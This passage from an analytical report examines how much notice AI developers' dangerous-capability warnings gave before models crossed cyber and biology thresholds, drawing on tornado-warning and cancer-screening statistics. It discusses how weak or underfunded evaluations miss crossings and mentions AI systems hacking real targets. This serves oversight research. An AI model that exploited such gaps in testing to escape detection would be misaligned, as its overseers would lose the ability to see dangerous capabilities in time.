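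Incidents outside the tests provide evidence of what AI systems can do against real targets. Mint's *The latest scary-sounding AI milestone*, from August 2026, mentions "hacking other companies" among the abilities AI systems had shown in recent weeks. The best-known case is the July break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody had built these targets to be solvable, so the incidents are better evidence of practical ability than a simulation is. Like any demonstration, an incident gives only the latest possible date for the crossing, since the models may have been capable of it months earlier. The strength of the evidence also depends on how well the victims were defended.

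These results are enough to bound both of OpenAI's cyber cases. OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High on 19 November 2025, so that is the earliest date for the crossing to High. The latest is 1 September 2026, when OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, since a model at Critical has presumably passed High as well. GPT-5.3-Codex doesn't narrow this range, because OpenAI designated it High only as a precaution. The warning of 19 November came 78 days before that designation, but between 0 and 286 days before the crossing. If an analyst accepts the Hugging Face break-in as proof of High capability, the maximum falls to about eight months.

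For Critical, the latest crossing date is also 1 September 2026, so the warning of 7 August gave at most 25 days' notice. It gave none if Astra already had the ability when OpenAI tested it in early August. OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.6 Sol as High gives an earliest date, if the company's tests showed what that model could do.

### Anthropic's biology lead under three hypotheses

Without a latest date, an analyst can still ask how the lead changes with different assumptions about the crossing. Three plausible dates for Anthropic's biology case correspond roughly to three of its models:

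- The crossing came four months before the warning, in October 2024, with the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lead is then −4 months. The VCT scores support this date.
- It came with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, so the lead is the familiar 87 days, or 2.9 months. Little evidence favours this exact date apart from Anthropic's decision to designate the model.
- It came nine months after the warning, in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The lead is then 9 months. The laboratory trial fits this date better than the others, since it found no clear benefit from the models of the previous summer.

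An analyst who finds the laboratory evidence more convincing might give these hypotheses weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The average lead is then:

0.2 × (−4) + 0.3 × 2.9 + 0.5 × 9 = −0.8 + 0.87 + 4.5 ≈ 4.6 months

Someone who trusts the virology scores more might reverse the weights:

0.5 × (−4) + 0.3 × 2.9 + 0.2 × 9 = −2 + 0.87 + 1.8 ≈ 0.7 months

These weights are illustrative and don't come from any experiment or survey. Two people who agree on every published date and score could still choose different weights, so that one estimates an average lead of more than four months and the other about three weeks. With the weight on Opus 4 fixed at 0.3, the average lead stays positive until the weight on the early crossing reaches about 0.55.

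The average also doesn't show the probability that the warning came too late, which a safety team would most want to know. That probability is 20% with the first set of weights and 50% with the second. An analyst should report it alongside the average, because several months of unneeded notice in one scenario don't compensate for a late warning in another.

None of the three hypotheses covers the possibility that Anthropic's models have still not crossed the threshold. If they had not crossed it by late October 2026, the lead would be at least 20 months. Replacing the nine months in the first calculation with "at least 20" raises the average to at least 10.1 months. That average has no upper limit because the crossing may never happen, so it is better to report such a case as "at least 20 months" than to include it in a mean.

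#### The other measures

The choice of hypothesis affects the other measures of lead as well.

| Measure | October 2024 | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar lead | −4 months | 2.9 months | 9 months |
| Generations, by family name | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Generations, by release | −1 | 1 | At least 4 |
| Growth in effective compute at 15x a year | 0.4x | 1.9x | 7.6x |
| Safeguard margin at crossing | −210 days | 0 days | 186 days |

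Counting lead time in model families hides most of the difference between the three hypotheses. The early crossing gives a lead of zero generations because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both belong to the Claude 3 family, although the warning came one release too late. The other two hypotheses each give a lead of one generation, even though Anthropic released at least Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 during the longer of the two leads.

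Measured in effective compute, the warning could have fallen far short of the 6x buffer Anthropic aimed for in 2023 or exceeded it, depending on the crossing date. With a crossing in October 2024, the factor would be 0.4, meaning that Anthropic had already passed the threshold and had about 2.5 times the threshold's effective compute (1 ÷ 0.4) when it gave the warning. With a crossing in November 2025, effective compute would have grown 7.6-fold between the warning and the crossing.

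The safeguard margin is the number of days from 22 May 2025, when the ASL-3 safeguards took effect, to the crossing. If the crossing was early, a model above the threshold was publicly available for 210 days with only ASL-2 safeguards. If it was late, the ASL-3 safeguards took effect 186 days before the crossing. The first set of weights gives an average margin of 0.2 × (−210) + 0.5 × 186 = 51 days, and the reversed weights give 0.5 × (−210) + 0.2 × 186 ≈ −68 days. The average lead is positive with either set, but the average margin changes sign, so the answer to whether Anthropic was ready in time depends on the weights.

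### How to narrow the bounds

Developers could narrow the range most directly by retesting models they have kept. Anthropic could choose a test and a pass mark, publish both, and then run the test on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. The crossing date would fall between the date of the last model to fail and that of the first to pass.

If newer models are always at least as capable as older ones, two trials are enough to determine which of the three hypotheses is correct or whether no crossing occurred. The developer would test Opus 4 first, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet if Opus 4 passed or Opus 4.5 if it failed. Using few trials matters because each laboratory trial is expensive and takes months.

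The pass mark has to be set before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise, a company that wanted to show it had given plenty of notice could pick a demanding threshold, which would make the crossing date later, and a critic could pick an easy one. With a mark fixed in advance, such as a doubling of the share of novices who finish the core sequence, both would have to accept the same date.

AISI already does something similar in cybersecurity. It has run models as old as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on The Last Ones, so readers can compare them with Mythos Preview on the same attack. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older models, because AISI gave those two at most 10 million tokens and the newest ones up to 100 million. Retests meant to date a crossing should use equal budgets. AISI also plans practice networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to an attack, which would provide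 evidence about thresholds that involve well-defended targets.

A retest would also have to separate what a model could do from what people could get out of it at the time. An old model may do much better with today's prompting methods and tools. That result matters for theft, because a thief can keep the weights and wait for better methods. It is weaker evidence of whether ordinary users were getting dangerous help in 2024. Testers could run each stored model once with the methods of its time and once with current ones, and publish both crossing dates. In trials with human participants, they should also assign people at random to the old and new models, because recruits in 2026 probably know more about using AI than recruits in 2024 did.

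Laboratory trials would need more people or easier tasks. If 6.6% of novices finish without AI, then by the standard formula a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A cheaper option is to score partial progress, as they did with their 22 steps, since nearly everyone completes some of them. The developer would then have to say in advance how much partial progress counts as a crossing, and no company has published such a figure.

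## Scoring missed warnings, false alarms and unresolved cases

Four of the developers' warnings came before a designation, with leads of 25, 78, 87 and 142 days. Their median is 82.5 days, so early-warning tests give about twelve weeks' notice if we count only the warnings that worked. This leaves out designations that came without notice, alerts that have not yet led to anything, and false alarms.

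### Why the average needs the failures

Research on software vulnerabilities shows how misleading such a median can be. *ThreatLens* (Motamedi Sedeh, Shahrivar and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of predicting which flaws would soon enter the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be under attack. A method counted as giving warning of a flaw if it ranked the flaw among the week's 50 most urgent before the flaw entered the catalogue. EPSS, an existing score of how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, gave warning of 25 of the 92 flaws, while the researchers' best method gave warning of 90. Yet the median warning times were 24 and 25 days, because each median covered only the flaws that the method caught.

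Counting each missed flaw as a lead time of zero makes the difference between the two methods clear. EPSS missed 67 of the 92 flaws, so its median lead time drops to zero, while the better method's median barely changes.

American weather forecasters score tornado warnings in much the same way. According to NOAA's *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes*, a dataset from the agency that runs the National Weather Service, the official average includes every tornado that struck without a warning. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, show that giving these tornadoes a lead of zero makes the average a product of two numbers:

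average lead = share of tornadoes warned in advance × average lead of those warnings

Forecasters warned of 26% of tornadoes in advance in 1986 and 70% in 2011. Throughout that period, their advance warnings came about 18.8 minutes ahead on average. If tornadoes without advance warning count as zero, the average lead rose from roughly 0.26 × 18.8 = 4.9 minutes to 0.70 × 18.8 = 13.2 minutes because forecasters warned of a larger share of tornadoes. Brooks and Correia caution that the combined figure hides which of the two numbers has changed, so it makes sense to publish both. Of the five AI cases that ended in a designation, 80% had advance notice, with an average lead of 83 days, which gives a combined figure of 0.8 × 83 ≈ 66 days.

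### Rules for each outcome

The scoring rules have to allow for AI warnings that can stay unresolved for years. A tornado warning, by contrast, expires within about an hour, so forecasters soon know whether it was right.

| Outcome | Lead to record | False alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, then a designation | Days between the two | No |
| Designation with no earlier warning | Zero | No |
| Warning on the day of the designation, or later | Zero | No |
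| Warning, but no designation yet | More than the warning's current age | Undecided |
| Warning, but the developer rules the event out or the warning lapses | None | Yes |

A late warning has a negative lead time, but an average shouldn't use the negative number. Otherwise, a developer that warned 19 days late would score worse than one that never warned. The Weather Service's rules for flash floods avoid this by converting negative leads to zero, according to the National Academies. An analyst can still list the days of delay separately.

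An alert with no designation yet stays in the record as a censored case. Leaving it out would make lead times look shorter than they are, because cases with short leads close sooner and so are overrepresented among the closed cases in any given year.

False alarms are the hardest outcome to score fairly, since the developer that gave the warning usually also decides whether to withdraw it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) describes how motivated reasoning could distort that decision. Staff working to a tight deadline might dismiss the first signs of danger as false positives, then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. An analyst should therefore accept a developer's claim to have ruled the event out only if the developer used a test and pass mark chosen before the warning.

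Misses are easy to overlook. The record of seven warnings lists what developers announced and whether a designation followed, so it would omit any designation that nobody had announced beforehand. Counting misses would require a complete list of designations and a search for warnings that preceded each one.

### What the rules do to the median

The table adds the neglected outcomes one at a time.

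| Cases included | Leads in days, in order | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Four warnings that came before a designation | 25, 78, 87, 142 | (78 + 87) ÷ 2 = 82.5 |
| The same, plus one missed event | 0, 25, 78, 87, 142 | 78 |
| The same, plus two unresolved alerts older than 142 days | 0, 25, 78, 87, 142, over 142, over 142 | 87 |

The median can be calculated without knowing the final length of the two unresolved leads. If the alerts end in designations at all, their leads will be longer than 142 days, so they belong at the end of the row. An alert that had been open for only 40 days would be harder to place. If the second row also included one, the median could end up anywhere between 59 and 82.5 days.

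The public record falls between the second and third rows. Google DeepMind's biology case is a miss with a lead of zero, because the alert and the precautionary designation came on the same day. The company's cyber alert was at least 202 days old in February 2026 and had not led to a designation. The six leads are therefore 0, 25, 78, 87, 142 and over 202 days, with a median of 82.5. The four successes have the same median, because the miss is below all of them and the unresolved alert is above them.

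An analyst who doesn't count the precautionary release of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as a designation could also score Google's biology case as a second unresolved alert. If the case then stayed unresolved for more than 142 days, its lead would go from the shortest to one of the longest, and the median would rise to (87 + 142) ÷ 2 = 114.5 days.

Unresolved cases are a bigger problem for the mean than for the median. Counting the cyber alert at its known minimum of 202 days gives a mean of (0 + 25 + 78 + 87 + 142 + 202) ÷ 6 = 89 days. If Google turned out to have designated Gemini 4 Argon at this threshold on 30 September 2026, the alert's lead would be 425 days and the mean would rise to 126, but the median would still be 82.5.

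### Too few cases for a stable average

According to NOAA, forecasters issue about 2,900 tornado warnings a year. The three AI developers issued seven usable warnings in three years.

Five closed leads can establish little about the true median lead time. Each lead has an even chance of being above or below the true median, so the chance that all five are on the same side of it is 2 × (1/2)^5 ≈ 6%. The range from the shortest lead to the longest, 0 to 142 days, therefore has about a 94% chance of containing the true median. The 94% figure depends on the cases being independent and coming from one stable process, but three of the five come from OpenAI, and the biology cases relied on overlapping tests.

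The date assigned to a single warning can also change the median lead. If OpenAI's biology warning is dated to June 2025 instead of February, its lead falls from 142 days to 29. The five leads are then 0, 25, 29, 78 and 87 days, and the median falls from 78 days to 29.

The cases also differ in kind, so a list of them all is more useful than any average. A median that mixes biology with hacking, and High with Critical, doesn't describe the notice for any particular threshold. The National Weather Service has thousands of warnings to study, yet its directive on scoring forecasts, *Verification* (2022), tells managers not to rate individual forecasters by their scores alone, partly because no two forecasters face the same series of challenges. The same caution applies to ranking three AI companies on two or three warnings each.

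### Earlier alerts and more false alarms

A developer can lengthen its lead time by lowering the alert threshold. With a threshold of ten solved problems, the Larch warning came 184 days before the crossing. With a threshold of six, which Larch-1 reached on 1 February, it would have come 212 days before, a gain of 28 days. But if three of the developer's smaller models also score between six and nine, and none of their successors becomes dangerous, the lower threshold also adds three false alarms.

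After the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011, there were calls for fewer false alarms, and in 2012 forecasters apparently began to require more evidence before issuing a tornado warning. The share of tornadoes with advance warning fell from 70% in 2011 to about 50% from 2013 onwards. The average lead time of advance warnings also fell, from 18.8 minutes before 2012 to 15.6 minutes afterwards. Brooks and Correia attribute part of the decline to a drop in the usual warning duration from 45 minutes to 30. They found no sign that forecasters had become less skilled. They estimate that each percentage point cut from the false alarm ratio at that time lowered the detection rate by about two points.

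About three in four tornado warnings were false alarms in the years before the change. Of the seven AI warnings, five led to a designation, one was a false alarm and one is unresolved, so the false alarm ratio among resolved warnings is 1 in 6, or 17%. The low ratio could mean that the developers' tests are accurate, or that developers warned only when a threshold was already very close. Unlike forecasters, who can't influence whether a tornado occurs, developers can also keep a doubtful warning from becoming a false alarm by making a precautionary designation.

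The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much they cost compared with misses. According to the Weather Service's directive, deliberately over-forecasting a rare event may be justified when a miss is expensive, as with fog at airports. Suppose Larch's developer would spend $10 million preparing for a crossing that never comes, and would lose $200 million if a crossing caught it unprepared. If preparing would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of a crossing is above 10 ÷ 200 = 5%, which means accepting up to 19 false alarms for every correct one. Brooks and Correia knew of no estimate of these costs for tornadoes, and the costs for AI are probably harder to estimate. Preparing for a false alarm is not entirely wasted, because the developer can use many of the same safeguards later.

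#### Anthropic's 2023 remark

The record contains one false alarm. In its September 2023 policy, Anthropic said that its next generation of models could qualify for ASL-3, but it released the Claude 3 family under ASL-2. The false alarm was mild, since Anthropic defined ASL-3 in that policy as the "next level of risk" and was saying little more than that its next models might be one step more dangerous.

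An analyst who dropped the rule about lapsed warnings could count the remark as a warning of Claude Opus 4 instead of a false alarm. Anthropic's lead would then grow from 87 days to 611. The mean of the five closed leads would rise from 66 days to 171, while the median would stay at 78.

#### Google's two alerts

Google DeepMind's biology alert came too late to give the public any notice. Its cyber alert may have come too early, since it stayed on through Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro without a designation.

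Without a time limit, an open alert can never be counted as a false alarm, because a later model might still cross the threshold. But any limit is somewhat arbitrary. If alerts lapsed after a year, the cyber alert would have become a false alarm on 1 August 2026. A designation of Argon on 30 September would then have come 60 days too late to count, though without the limit it would have given the longest lead in the record. Google could avoid this problem by saying, when an alert goes off, how long it expects the warning to apply.

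### When a longer lead changes nothing

Lead-time bias is cancer researchers' term for the mistake of treating earlier detection as a benefit in itself. The National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers* gives the example of a man who learns at 67, after symptoms appear, that he has lung cancer, and dies at 70. Five-year survival for a group of patients like him is 0%. If screening had found their cancers at 60 and they had still died at 70, five-year survival would have been 100%, although none of them would have lived longer.

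Lowering Larch's alert threshold could have the same effect. The lead grows by 28 days, but if the developer still starts work on its safeguards in March, they will be ready on the same day as before. The closer equivalent of the patient living longer is having the safeguards ready when the model becomes dangerous.

Screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused harm. In the institute's example, 40% of 1,000 patients with progressive cancer survive for five years. Screening then adds 2,000 people with harmless cancers, all of whom survive, so the survival rate rises to 2,400 ÷ 3,000 = 80% even though the number of deaths stays the same. Precautionary designations could inflate the record of AI warnings in a similar way. Four of the five closed cases ended in such a designation, and if those models never had the dangerous ability, the only thing the warnings correctly predicted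 was that the developers would be cautious.

Screening is more likely to catch slow-growing cancers, because they spend longer in the stage where a test can find them before symptoms appear. Similarly, a dangerous AI capability that improves slowly spends longer between the alert threshold and the capability threshold, while one that improves quickly may pass both between two tests. The lead times developers record therefore probably overstate how much warning they would get of the fastest changes.

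Screening researchers can't observe when a patient would have developed symptoms, so they also have to estimate lead times. *Evaluation of the Slovenian Breast Cancer Screening Programme* used a model of tumour growth to estimate a median lead of 1.23 years for cancers found by screening. It assigned a lead of zero to women who had not attended and to those whose cancer appeared between screenings. However, the National Cancer Institute trusts only randomized trials that compare deaths as evidence of whether screening saves lives. Nobody can run such a trial on AI developers, so the safeguard margin is probably the best available substitute.

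### How test sensitivity affects misses and delays

Bova and colleagues offer a mathematical model of how misses come about. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale and give the tests a detection rate at each level of danger. The estimated danger of an AI model is the highest level at which a test detects something. The chance that testers have still not noticed a crossing falls exponentially as AI models move past the threshold:

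chance of a miss = e^(−detection rate × distance past the threshold)

In the paper's example, the danger scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and AI models rise one level per time step. A strong set of tests has four times the detection rate of a weak set and detects the crossing after an average of 0.5 time steps, compared with 1.5 for the weak set. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 per level reproduce these averages. With the weak tests, the chance that the crossing is still undetected at level 10 is e^(−0.5 × 5) ≈ 0.08.

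Bova and colleagues then suppose that evaluators run short of resources and the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6. For the weak tests, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to e^(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) ≈ 0.4. The strong tests miss it only about 10% of the time, because they usually detect it before level 6. If the threshold is above level 6, both sets of tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

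Cutting testing lowers the average delay for the weak tests from 1.5 steps to 1.27, even though it makes misses about five times as likely. The average includes only the crossings that the testers detect, and with little testing above level 6, they detect few of the late ones. Anyone who judged the tests by that average would conclude that cutting them had helped.

These delays start at the crossing, so they are negative leads. The same formula also applies to an alert threshold set two levels below the capability threshold. The weak tests have a 1 − e^(−0.5 × 2) ≈ 63% chance of setting off the alert before the model becomes dangerous, and the strong tests have a 98% chance.

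The model can't show where to set the alert, because Bova and colleagues assume no false positives. In their model, a test for a level of danger above the AI system's true level always comes back negative, so more testing never causes a false alarm. They made this assumption to keep the mathematics manageable and suggest relaxing it in future work. Their numbers are illustrative, and they acknowledge that detection rates are hard to estimate from real evaluations. Still, the model supports their advice to split a limited testing budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers.

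### Forecasting an ability during training

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) measured both lead time and false alarms in an experiment small enough to repeat many times. Howe trained tiny transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on artificial languages to study induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came after it last time. Induction appears suddenly in training, but a simpler component that attends to the previous token forms first and can serve as a warning.

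In 30 training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the warning came a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of training. A rule based on the model's training loss was equally good at predicting the order in which the runs would acquire the ability, but gave only 50 steps' notice. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before applying it to new configurations. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and 9 of 10 with a different language.

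To measure false alarms, Howe trained networks that could not acquire the ability, for example because their training data contained no repetition. The simple warning signal did well at first, but in a language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, it gave a false alarm in all 10 runs without the ability. Combining it with a sign of the ability in the model's behaviour produced no false alarms in 33 such runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence.

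Howe's scoring rules resemble those for AI developers. An alarm after the event scores zero, and an event without an alarm is a miss. Runs that would have gained the ability with more training form a separate group, because an alarm in one of them is reasonable even though the event never happened. Google's cyber alert may be such a case.

The method is far from ready for the largest models. Howe studied one harmless ability in small networks, and researchers don't know the precursor component for most dangerous abilities. A leading developer trains each large model once, so it has no comparable runs to study and no run in which it deliberately blocked the ability. Changes in training methods can also change the gap between warning and ability. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each step, the gap became 2.27 times as long. A rule that expressed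 the gap as a fraction of training time worked better and passed a further test on five new runs, but Howe can't yet explain why that fraction stays nearly constant or say whether it would for other abilities.
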